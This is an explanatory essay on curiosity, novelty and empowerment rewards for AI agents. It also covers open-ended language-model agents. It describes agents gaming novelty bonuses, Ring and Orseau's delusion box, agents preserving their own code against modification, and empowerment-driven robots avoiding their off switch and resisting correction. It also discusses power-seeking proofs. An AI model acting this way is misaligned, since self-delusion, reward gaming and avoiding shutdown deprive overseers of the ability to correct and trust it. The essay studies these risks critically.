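Even a perfect comparison network would reward variety that takes many actions to produce. A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion settings, and many of them are dozens of turns apart. These settings are as novel as distant rooms when novelty is measured by reachability.

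### Caught between two rooms

Noise can trap an agent even if it has no button that produces noise. In the random-network paper, Burda and colleagues compared their bonus with one based on a forward model's prediction error, keeping the rest of the method as similar as possible. Both agents also received the game's score and played with sticky controls.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the forward model ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the edge of a room, it could not predict whether the controls would add an extra step and take it into the next one. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for the agent using random network distillation.

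The size of the gap may partly reflect a difference in the policy networks, since the agent that scored 8,152 had a memory. But Burda and colleagues also found a significant difference between agents with the same memoryless policy. They saw similar behaviour in two other games: Private Eye, where the scores were 33 and 8,666, and Pitfall!, where neither agent found any positive reward.

The sticky controls affect the agent everywhere, so the agent isn't switching any noise on. It is choosing a place where the noise has larger consequences. Suppose an extra step occurs with probability p = 0.25 and the two possible outcomes are a distance d apart in the forward model's features. The best single prediction lies between them and leaves an average squared error of

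p(1 − p)d².

In the middle of a room, an extra step moves the character slightly, and if d = 1, the reward is about 0.19. At the room's boundary, an extra step replaces the whole screen, and if d = 20, the reward is 75.

An agent rewarded for true surprisal would earn the same average reward in both places, because the uncertainty about the extra step is 0.81 bits in each, provided that the model can tell the two outcomes apart. The attraction to the boundary therefore comes from measuring surprise by squared error. An agent seeking surprisal would instead look for places where the same noise leads to more possible outcomes.

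Random network distillation avoids this trap, since both rooms soon become familiar, but its agents also produce novelty themselves. Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had collected all the rewards it knew how to get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stood between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that these moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to achieve. The agent did this when it had no extrinsic reward left to pursue, which is also the situation of an agent that is given none.

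### An endless supply of things to learn

Learning progress rewards an agent for improving, so it should protect the agent from being distracted by noise. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out in *OMNI* that the agent can still be distracted by tasks that are learnable but dull, such as repeatedly arranging silverware in slightly new configurations.

They tested this in a version of Crafter where the agent did not need to survive. A program chose which task the agent would practise next, favouring tasks where the agent's success rate was changing (learning progress). The researchers considered 15 of the tasks interesting. Another 90 merely repeated those, such as collecting anything from two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 were impossible for the agent. The agent learned 3 of the interesting tasks when tasks were chosen at random and 9 when they were chosen by learning progress.

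Zhang and colleagues then had a language model judge which tasks people would find interesting, and cut the weight of the others to a thousandth. The agent learned 14 of the 15, and more tasks overall, 82 compared with 55. Because the researchers decided what counted as boring and gave the language model examples of such judgements, the experiment is better evidence that an agent wastes effort by following learning progress alone than that a language model can judge which tasks are interesting.

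Crafter had a finite number of dull tasks, but an agent with a computer can create an unlimited number. The intrinsic reward it gets from them depends on how much calculation it can do.

**Pseudo-random numbers.** A *pseudo-random generator* is a program that stretches a short random number, the seed, into a long sequence that no reasonably fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. An agent can use one to build a noisy TV even in a world with no randomness. If the program turns a 128-bit seed into a million binary digits, an agent with ordinary computing power can't predict them better than chance, so its total surprisal is about a million bits.

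An ideal Bayesian reasoner that knows the program but not the seed can consider every possible seed. It expects to gain at most 128 bits of information and can then predict the rest of the sequence. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats such sequences as containing almost nothing a limited learner can learn. An agent rewarded for learning progress would therefore soon stop seeking them too. Rewarding information gain or learning progress rules out this source of novelty, but rewarding prediction error does not.

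In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber set out a later version of his learning-progress reward, which the agent earns when it finds a way to store its whole record of observations in fewer bits. Looks (2010) warned in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* that some things this drive makes interesting are not interesting to humans.

In a well-known objection, a machine encrypts a string of zeros and later reveals the key. Suppose the string is a million digits long and the key has 128 bits. Until the machine reveals the key, the agent has to store a million random-looking digits. The agent can then replace them with the key and a short program, and earn nearly a million bits of reward. The machine then picks a new key and starts again.

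Simpler measures of learning progress don't reward this, because they measure whether the agent predicts new observations better than before, and the digits under each new key are as unpredictable as those under the last. An ideal information-seeker can gain up to 128 bits a round forever if it counts every key as a fact about the world. If it treats the keys as coin tosses, it gains nothing more once it knows how the machine works.

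In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) study how an agent might predict what will bring future progress. Such predictions may not rule out the machine. If they rely on past progress, the machine should look promising, since every earlier round ended in a large reward.

In the Game of Life, each cell on a grid turns on or off at each step depending on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. There are 2¹⁸ rules of this type, so an ideal reasoner that can see the whole grid expects to gain at most 18 bits by learning which one applies. After that, it can calculate everything that follows from any starting pattern.

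A limited learner can't calculate that far ahead. Finzi and colleagues explain that it has to discover that certain shapes persist, move and collide in regular ways. They call the amount of structure such a learner can extract *epiplexity*, and estimate it roughly from how far the learner's error stays above its final level during training. By this measure, calculation alone can create new information. An agent can keep making larger grids and stranger patterns, and these can still yield learning progress as long as they contain something it hasn't learned.

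The Game of Life also shows how an agent might earn a novelty bonus by breaking things. In the blog post *How to Break Your Random Network Distillation*, a programmer built a pattern that repeats every 30 steps because one part absorbs the moving shapes that another part fires. After the predictor network had learned the cycle, the programmer removed the absorbing part. The shapes then wrapped around the grid and destroyed the pattern, and the novelty bonus rose. The agent in this demonstration could not act, but one that could edit the grid would have had a reason to remove the absorbing part.

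Ruling out all manufactured variety would rule out some that is valuable. Finzi and colleagues give the examples of mathematicians reasoning from axioms and AlphaZero, a program that learned board games at a superhuman level by playing against itself. Both learn from material that an ideal reasoner could have worked out from the axioms or the rules of the game. A drive that ignored everything of this kind would exclude mathematics along with pointless puzzles. Epiplexity doesn't separate the two either, because it measures the amount of structure and not its usefulness.

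### The delusion box

An agent that can alter its own inputs doesn't need to change anything else in the world. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which agents would do this, given the following premises:

1. The agent knows the world only through its observations.
2. Each observation passes through a device, the *delusion box*, before it reaches the agent. At first the box leaves observations unchanged.
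3. At every step, the agent can give the box a program that replaces its observations with others.
4. The rest of the world can't see this program, so it can't respond to it.
5. The agent has explored enough to believe that such a box probably exists.
6. The agent chooses the actions with the highest expected value by its own measure.

**A reward-seeking agent** receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observation. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most

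P·r + (1 − P)·1,

where the 1 generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P > 1/(2 − r). If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5, it will use the box when it is more than 67% sure that the box exists. At r = 0, the threshold is 50%, and at r = 0.9 it is 91%.

These figures are upper limits. If the agent expects the same average reward r whether or not there is a box, it will use the box by the time P exceeds r. In the first example, this lowers the threshold from 67% to 50%. A more successful agent needs to be surer, but any agent that expects less than a perfect reward will switch at some point.

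**A goal-seeking agent** has a goal defined by what it observes, and the value of reaching that goal halves with every step of delay. Suppose the agent would need 10 steps to reach the goal by acting in the world, but the box can produce the right observations in 3. Using the box is worth at least P/2³ and acting in the world is worth 1/2¹⁰, so the agent uses the box if the probability P exceeds 1/128, or about 0.8%.

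**A prediction-seeking agent** gets a reward for each correct prediction. While identifying its world, it makes roughly one error for each bit of that world's prior improbability. Suppose it initially gives worlds with a delusion box a total probability of 1 in 8, and its actual world a probability of about 1 in a million. It will make about 3 errors before it is convinced that there is a box, but about 20 before it knows which world it is in. It will therefore program the box to show something predictable, which avoids the remaining errors but leaves it unable to see the world.

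**A knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. In the same example, using the box can never bring the probability of the remaining worlds below 1 in 8, because every world with a box would show the agent the same output from its own program. Looking at the real world can bring it down to 1 in a million, so constant use of the box would defeat the agent's purpose.

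Ring and Orseau claim only that the optimal agent, which plans as if it already knew how the true world will respond, won't consistently use the box. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

The argument does not fully support that recommendation. It gives a reason to expect that the agent will keep investigating the world, but not that it will do so harmlessly or accept correction. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the world read and rewrite the agent's program. In one simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. The knowledge-seeking agent has a broader goal, but it must also keep the world from modifying it, because it can keep learning only while it can still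 choose its actions intelligently.

### Does the argument apply to trained agents?

Ring and Orseau assume that agents have unlimited computing power and that their worlds follow a deterministic program. They present their conclusions as "statements" with "arguments" because they could not rigorously prove all of them.

Determinism matters because Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker seeks entropy, meaning that it chooses actions that make its observations as unpredictable as possible. In a deterministic world it behaves like an information-seeker, but in a world with truly random events, noise would attract it.

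Unlimited computing power matters because the agent wrote the program that the box runs. An ideal reasoner can work out everything the program will show, so it learns nothing by watching. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that scores a point for every wrong prediction, which is close to prediction-error curiosity, and say that it can't benefit from the box either.

A trained agent can earn reward from a delusion box that it programs itself. If it is rewarded for prediction error, it can have the box run a pseudo-random generator, and its forward model will keep making errors even though the agent chose the program. If it is rewarded for learning progress, it can have the box run the Game of Life from a new starting pattern each time. In both cases the output is new to the agent's networks, although an ideal reasoner would find nothing new in it. So the claim that knowledge-seeking agents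 avoid deluding themselves doesn't automatically apply to agents with approximate bonuses.

No experiment described here gave a trained agent a complete delusion box, but the agents that fired at nothing or filled their own screens with noise used a crude version of one. Most of these agents had simple prediction-error rewards, and better approximations of information gain would probably resist these particular tricks. But every approximation depends on networks and memories inside a computer, which an agent might also learn to alter. A bug in the Game of Life demonstration once replaced the random target network at the start of each episode. The predictor had to learn its task again every time, so the novelty bonus went up although nothing in the world had changed.

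## Agents rewarded for control over their own future

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, hoping to capture what is common to drives such as staying healthy, accumulating money and becoming the leader of a gang. In *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018) contrast a curious agent, which draws information from its environment, with an empowered agent, which can send information into it.

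### Counting outcomes

The definition treats acting as sending a message. The agent's next n actions, A, are the message sent, and the observation that follows them, S, is the message received. The *mutual information* between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the entropy of the later observation, and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once the agent's actions are known. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) across all ways of choosing the actions. Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*.

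In a deterministic world, the actions determine the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when every reachable outcome is equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ of the number of reachable outcomes.

Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, and a blocked move leaves it where it is. In the open, it can end up in any of 5 cells after one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, it can end up in only 3.

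| Position | Outcomes in 1 step | Bits | Outcomes in 2 steps | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Trapped or dead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two steps on open floor allow 25 sequences of actions, but many end in the same cell, and only the 13 cells the agent can reach count.

Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. In an example from Salge and Polani's *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), an agent may like standing at the edge of a cliff because it could jump. It won't jump if climbing back would be slow, and if it might slip, it will stand a little further back.

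To seek empowerment, an agent needs a model of what its actions lead to. It typically works out the empowerment of each state it could enter next and moves to the state where it is highest. Unlike a novelty bonus, empowerment does not depend on where the agent has been, so it doesn't fade with familiarity, and two copies with the same model in the same position have the same incentives.

### Two televisions

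Imagine one television that jumps to a random one of eight channels at every step, whatever the agent does, and another with eight buttons that each select a channel. For the random television, the next picture has an entropy of 3 bits, and knowing the agent's action removes none of it, so empowerment is 3 − 3 = 0. For the television with buttons, the action determines the picture, so empowerment is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. Once the agent has learned how both televisions work, each step is worth:

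| Reward | Random channel (bits) | Eight working buttons (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprisal | 3 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 3 |

Empowerment therefore solves the original noisy-TV problem but makes the television attractive for as long as it works. The agent receives the 3 bits for being able to press the buttons, even if it never presses one.

A television with one button that picks a channel at random is an intermediate case. The agent can choose whether to change the channel, but not which one comes next. Since one press in eight lands on the same channel, the agent's empowerment is about 0.72 bits, a little less than with a light switch.

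An agent that seeks empowerment can also mistake a place it hasn't learned to predict for a truly random one because, as Salge and colleagues point out, the two look the same in its model. The agent may then stay away, even though exploring the place would give it more control in the long run.

Measuring empowerment in bits also ignores how much each outcome matters. A lever that stops a train gives an agent 1 bit of control, while a combination lock with ten billion settings gives it 33 bits if it has time to turn all the dials. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, warn that an agent can score highly by disturbing "controllable but meaningless variables". When the quantities an agent controls are continuous, its empowerment may have no upper limit. An agent that can place a block at any of a thousand distinguishable positions has about 10 bits of control, and a finer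 sensor would give it more.

One remedy is to choose which variables count towards the agent's control. This works, but the designer then has to decide what is worth controlling, which is part of the specification that the drive was supposed to replace.

### Staying central and staying able to act

Agents rewarded only for empowerment usually move to positions from which they can go in many directions. In *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) trained such an agent to control a simulated pendulum. The agent swung the pendulum up from the bottom and balanced it at the top.

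Computing empowerment exactly is impractical in larger worlds, so Ji and colleagues estimate it from *skills*, a set of policies the agent can choose from. A classifier predicts which skill the agent was using from where it started and ended up. If eight skills lead to eight places that the classifier can always tell apart, the agent has at least 3 bits of empowerment. A separate policy then learns to reach states where the estimate is high.

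A simulated ant rewarded for control over its own future walked to the middle of a closed arena and stayed there. When the reward counted only control over a ball's position, the ant walked to the ball. In another environment, a robot gripper settled behind three blocks, where it could knock them in different directions. Agents using two earlier empowerment methods mostly failed to do these things, and they barely moved in the arena without the ball.

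Empowered agents also avoid dying even when death carries no penalty, because a dead agent can't influence anything. The curious Atari agents, by contrast, avoided death because it sent them back to a boring screen. In the survival game Craftax-Classic, Ji and colleagues' empowered agents learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. An agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive learned survival skills but none of the more complex crafting.

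The same preference can change how an agent carries out a task. Zhao and colleagues built a 20-by-20 box divided by a thick wall with two tunnels. The middle tunnel was closer to the goal but narrower. An agent in it bumped into the walls more often, and from the middle of the tunnel it couldn't get out within the five steps over which they measured empowerment. The agent's reward was

r = 1 (on reaching the goal) + β · empowerment.

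As β increased, the agent came to prefer the wider tunnel, although that route took longer. This supports the claim that empowerment makes an agent more cautious, but the experiment included a goal reward, so it doesn't show what the agent would do without one. "Safe" here means that the agent keeps its own ability to act, and the middle tunnel posed no danger to anyone else.

Like any steady bonus, empowerment can outweigh a one-off reward if its weight is too high. Here reaching the goal ended the episode and the discount factor was 0.95, so with a bonus averaging more than 0.05 a step, the agent would do better never to reach it. Salge and Polani describe a milder conflict in a physical robot. Its programmers had told it to follow a person, but it also maintained its empowerment and avoided a narrow passage between itself and the person.

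### Rebuilding the surroundings

An agent that can move things can also gain control by changing its world. Salge and colleagues tested this in a simulated world of blocks, similar to Minecraft. Their agent could move, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. With 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, the agent had about 15 quadrillion possible sequences, so the program tried 1,000 at random and counted how many different locations they reached.

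In one experiment, the same program controlled three different bodies, each starting on a flat surface of earth blocks. The agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the blocks to build staircases. The flying agent treated blocks as obstacles and destroyed many of them. The agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not get out of a hole.

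That last agent shows how empowerment can discourage irreversible actions, but only those that reduce the agent's own options. The flying agent readily destroyed blocks, which is just as irreversible, because this gave it more room to move. Even the agent that stayed put counted the holes it could dig as reachable places, although it couldn't return from them. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, *sustainable empowerment*, that counts only places from which the agent can return.

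The rebuilt worlds suited the agents that had built them. The researchers calculated how much empowerment each of the other bodies would have had in the builder's place. The climber's world generally gave the other two less empowerment, and the flyer's cleared world suited neither of the other bodies. A second climber, however, could have used the first one's staircase straight away.

In another test, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of its world. Nearly every agent immediately picked up a block, placed it over the lava and crossed. The program contained nothing about bridges, but picking up the block and placing it each gave the agent more options. The agents had an exact model of their world, which made this much easier than it would be for an agent that has to learn one.

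When the lava spread, agents with the same starting position found different solutions. Some built an island, some dug tunnels, and some stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. The program's random sampling caused the differences. So although empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's past, a designer may not be able to predict which changes the agent will make.

Ji and colleagues found similar behaviour in agents that had to learn. In Craftax-Classic, their agents gathered wood and saplings and made tools. Early in training, the agents also built shelters from plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared. After a billion steps, they consistently unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements. Ji and colleagues report that the best earlier result for an intrinsic exploration method with the same amount of training was about 5.5.

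The comparison makes empowerment look somewhat better than it is. The researchers counted only control over the agent's inventory, which steered the agent towards the game's many achievements that involve collecting or making things. They left out health partly because counting it would have rewarded skills for lowering it.

Shah, Polani and colleagues extended empowerment to groups of interacting agents in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026). They found characteristic forms of organisation in two settings, a pair of agents joined by a tendon and a simulated flock.

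### The case for a robot that keeps its options open

Salge and Polani propose empowerment as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. A robot can't easily apply these laws because it would have to understand words like "harm". Empowerment needs only a model of what actions lead to. They match each law to a different channel:

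- For self-preservation, the robot maximises its own empowerment.
- To protect a person, it maximises the influence of that person's actions on what the person later observes.
- For obedience, it maximises the influence of the person's actions on what the robot observes. This gives it a reason to stay within reach and respond predictably.

They want the robot to combine these with its main task, and they don't claim that the three are a complete account of ethical behaviour.

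The argument for self-preservation is that a robot should remain ready for whatever comes up. This is reasonable if its designer will specify a task later, since a robot damaged in a fall couldn't do it. But empowerment is never negative, so, like a reward of +1 per step in Breakout, it gives the robot a reason to avoid being switched off. An agent on open floor that earns 2.32 bits a step with a discount factor of 0.99 would even spend a hundred steps trapped, with no control at all, to prevent this, because it would still receive about 85 bits of discounted reward from the steps that followed.

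Salge and Polani simulated a robot in a room with a person and calculated the robot's empowerment at each point. A safety mechanism turned the robot off when it came too close to the person, so its empowerment fell to zero there. A robot that sought high empowerment would therefore keep away from people because they can cause it to shut down. This might be harmless or even useful here, but a robot that avoids its off switch resists correction.

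A computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game behaved in a similar way. The human player could shoot arrows, and the companion's model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, so the companion avoided the line of fire. The game's researchers reduced this avoidance by having the companion assume that the player would never choose an action that killed it. The equivalent would be to have a robot assume that nobody will press its off switch. That may keep the robot from running away, but only while it holds this false belief.

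### Power as a means and power as an end

Many researchers expect capable agents to seek power even if nobody rewards them for it, because power helps with almost any goal. Turner (2022) proved in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep the agent's options open and avoid deactivation. An empowerment reward might therefore seem to add little to what agents would do without it.

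In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) represents a situation by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about in it. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries plus others. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the situation that gives more power than the one that gives less.

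His proof assumes that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. An agent that gets zero reward in every state it can reach has no such preference, so it has no use for power as a means to an end. Rewarding it for empowerment gives it a reason to acquire power.

The reward also removes a limit on power-seeking that Tarsney identified. He proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In a version of his example with four possible outcomes, the agent can pick between two abilities:

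- It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely.
- It can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

Suppose four outcomes are equally likely, and an agent can either rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is indifferent among the rest will prefer to rule that one out. An agent that wants one particular outcome will prefer to raise its probability, since ruling out another outcome would only raise it to 1/3. Which ability gives an agent more power therefore depends on its goals. An empowerment-maximiser can always compare situations because it assigns each one a number. Here it prefers the ability to rule out an outcome, which gives it log₂ 4 − log₂ 3, or about 0.42 bits, over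 the ability to raise a probability, which gives it about 0.21 bits.

Tarsney concludes that power's usefulness as a means to other goals may be of little help in predicting what agents do in a world with many competing powers, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things they want. It is more helpful for predicting what agents do when they have a good chance of near-absolute power. An agent rewarded only for empowerment has no other goals to give up, so by pursuing power it risks only the power it already has.

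Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, go further and argue that power-seeking arises from within even in an ideal reward-seeker. They study Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan. Their central equation has the form

estimated empowerment = true empowerment − divergence,

where the divergence measures how far the agent's policy still is from the optimal one. As the agent learns, the divergence goes to zero and the estimate rises.

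This does not show that the agent seeks control. Suppose its true empowerment is 3 bits and the divergence is 1 bit. Learning raises the estimate from 2 bits to 3, but the agent's control over the world doesn't change. Showing that the agent seeks power would require a proof that it moves to states where its true empowerment is higher, which the equation doesn't provide.

Hayashi and Takahashi's other example is more convincing. Two regions offer the same short-term reward, but one gives the agent more control. An agent that maximises only that reward is indifferent between them, while an agent with an empowerment bonus chooses the region with more control. This follows directly from the definition of the bonus, without a theorem about ideal agents.

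How dangerous it is to reward an agent for control depends partly on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent with a horizon of 15 steps gains nothing from influence that takes longer to use. Doubling the number of reachable outcomes also adds only 1 bit of reward, whether from 5 to 10 or from a million to two million. These facts limit what the agent gains from a large grab for power, but they don't give it a reason to stop, because with no other reward, even a fraction of a bit determines what it does.

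### Rewarding people's control instead

Alternatively, a robot can maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own. Salge and Polani illustrate this with a laser that blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. When the person is near enough to walk through, their empowerment is highest if the robot stands in the beam, so the robot has a reason to stand there. Standing right next to the person lowers their empowerment, because the robot is then in the way.

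Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants to increase a person's influence over the future without having to work out what the person wants. The assistant learns to predict future states both with and without knowing the person's present action. It is rewarded when knowing the action makes a big difference to the prediction, because this means the person has a lot of influence.

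The first test of the new method used a grid where a simulated person walked to a goal and an assistant could move obstacles. With two obstacles, an earlier empowerment method did equally well and learned faster. With more obstacles, the new method did much better, and the earlier one did worse than an assistant acting at random.

They then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A network trained to imitate human players took the person's part. The average scores were:

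| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the person's reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, following the partner's lead instead of filling a second pot that was nearly full.

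The results show that an assistant can be useful to a simulated partner without knowing the partner's goal. They are weaker evidence that this is better than inferring the goal, because the method that inferred it did no better than random behaviour in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third.

Myers and colleagues also proved that, over long enough horizons, a high empowerment score guarantees the person a minimum average reward. The average covers all the goals the person might have, spread evenly across the possible states. Real people's goals aren't spread evenly, and an assistant can raise the average while getting in the way of a particular person's goal.

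The measure of empowerment has a further problem. To make estimation easier, it uses the influence of the actions the person tends to take, not of all available actions. If the person always does the same thing in a given situation, the action carries no information and the score is zero. Someone who tries eight options equally often can score up to 3 bits. An assistant rewarded on this measure could therefore gain by steering a decisive person into situations where they are indecisive.

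Later proposals change what counts as a person's power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) bases it on the person's ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want. The measure accounts for what people know about the AI's behaviour and what they expect others to do, whereas ordinary empowerment gives full credit for a sequence of actions that no one would think of trying.

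The objective of maximising human power could make an AI obedient without a separate rule requiring obedience. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) predicts that an AI with this objective would follow instructions, make conditional commitments, remove obstacles and get out of the way. A robot that reliably responds differently to each of eight commands gives its user 3 bits of empowerment, the same as the television with eight working buttons.

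### Whose control, and at whose cost

When an assistant is rewarded for how much control several people have, its designer has to decide how to combine it. Suppose a heavy crate must stand in front of either Anna's door or Ben's. If it blocks Anna's door, she can reach 2 places and Ben can reach 8. If it blocks Ben's, she can reach 16 and he can reach only the room he is in. An assistant rewarded only for Anna's control will put the crate in front of Ben's door and trap him.

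An assistant that maximises the sum of Anna's and Ben's empowerment could still trap Ben. The first arrangement gives 1 + 3 = 4 bits and the second gives 4 + 0 = 4 bits, so the assistant is indifferent between them. If trapping Ben gave Anna one more place to go, the assistant would trap him. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* therefore aims to distribute power fairly, both between people and over time. That requires a judgement about what is fair, which can't be derived from channel capacity.

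One agent's power need not come at another's expense. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete control over the order. He expects power to become at least partly competitive once people want different things and won't defer. The block world had examples of both, since a staircase helped any agent that could climb, while the flying agent cleared away blocks that a climber would have built with.

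A person may not want as many options as possible. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, and nobody would want an assistant to stop people having children for that reason. People also close off options, often deliberately, when they marry, choose a career or make a promise. Myers and colleagues also note that changing one sign in their method would produce an agent that minimises someone's control, which a politician could use against opponents.

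An AI that maximises human power may also seek power for itself, because a more capable assistant can give people more options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* calls it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power grows along with the AI's. It acknowledges that its objective may create some less desirable incentives, and suggests an extra term to discourage the AI from lying. The need for this term is a reason for caution, because people misled about what they can do have less control than the AI's score for them might suggest.

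## Language-model agents given no task

An assistant built from a language model can also be given no task, but it usually has no curiosity or empowerment reward to follow. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the network first to predict huge amounts of existing text, and then by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. After training, the network's learned parameters (weights) normally stay fixed, and the model receives no reward, whether or not it has a task.

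The model's behaviour without a task is therefore a *trained disposition*, meaning behaviour that its training has made likely given the text it receives. Curiosity, novelty-seeking and empowerment are *computed drives*, because a program calculates a number as the agent acts, and the agent learns or plans to increase it. A curious agent's bonus shrinks as it keeps returning to the same room, but a language model's probabilities are the same each time a user opens a new conversation with the same words. They change only if the text changes, for example when the surrounding program adds notes it saved earlier.

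A developer could add a computed drive, such as curiosity, to a language model. *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) proposes societies of language-model agents driven by curiosity, with no external reward. But arguments about reward-maximisers give little guidance on how an ordinary model without such a drive will behave, so researchers have to observe what it does.

### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

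Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models as agents three times each, telling them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each run had ten cycles. In each cycle, the agent could think, use its tools and write a private note to itself, which became the input for the next cycle. Its only tools let it store memories that lasted the whole run and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly but didn't start conversations.

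All the agents found something to do, and Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Reflection on its own nature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
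| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One o3 agent chose ant colonies as its subject and designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones. It related the marks to potential-based reward shaping and wrote a simulation in Python. It could not run the code, so it traced the program step by step and found four bugs.

A Gemini agent experimented on itself by predicting that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. Instead, it first read its stored description of itself. It then switched to predicting only the type of action. An Opus agent began with the puzzle of whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship, and moved on to theories of consciousness.

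No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its last cycle. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents had few ways to try with just a memory and a message box.

### How much the set-up decided

The patterns seem to depend on the model. Shuffling the eighteen labels at random among the runs would give three or more models three matching labels only about 1% of the time. But that calculation treats the runs as independent samples, and Szeider's settings made them unusually alike.

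The *temperature* setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. At a lower temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, which favours the likeliest option. At T = 0.2, a 60 to 40 split between two options becomes 88 to 12, and at 0 the program always picks the likeliest option. Szeider used temperatures between 0 and 0.2. A model that would start a project three times in five at ordinary settings could easily do so in three runs out of three at these temperatures.

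The instructions describe the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and tell it to choose what to explore, so the runs are poor evidence that models are curious of their own accord. They also explain that the agent exists in cycles and writes notes to itself, which makes its own situation one of the few subjects it has to explore.

Such wording can matter a lot. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that prompts that keep a model's attention on itself reliably lead GPT, Claude and Gemini models to claim experience. GPT-5 and o3 never discussed their own nature in Szeider's runs, but models from the same family evidently can with a different prompt.

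The operator also influenced some runs. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator told it that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. The Opus agent moved away from loose philosophical analogies because the operator objected to them. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini sent the operator the most messages, averaging 5.3 to 8.3 per run, while the o3 agents averaged 0.7. Those three models also account for nine of the eleven runs in the two inward-looking groups. Talking to the operator may have encouraged introspection, or introspective agents may have had more questions.

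### The same freedom with a computer

There doesn't seem to be a close replication of Szeider's study, but the AI Village is a looser comparison. In it, models from several companies are given computers with internet access and can send emails and build websites. The organisers usually give the agents a shared goal, such as raising money for charity, but in some weeks the agents choose their own.

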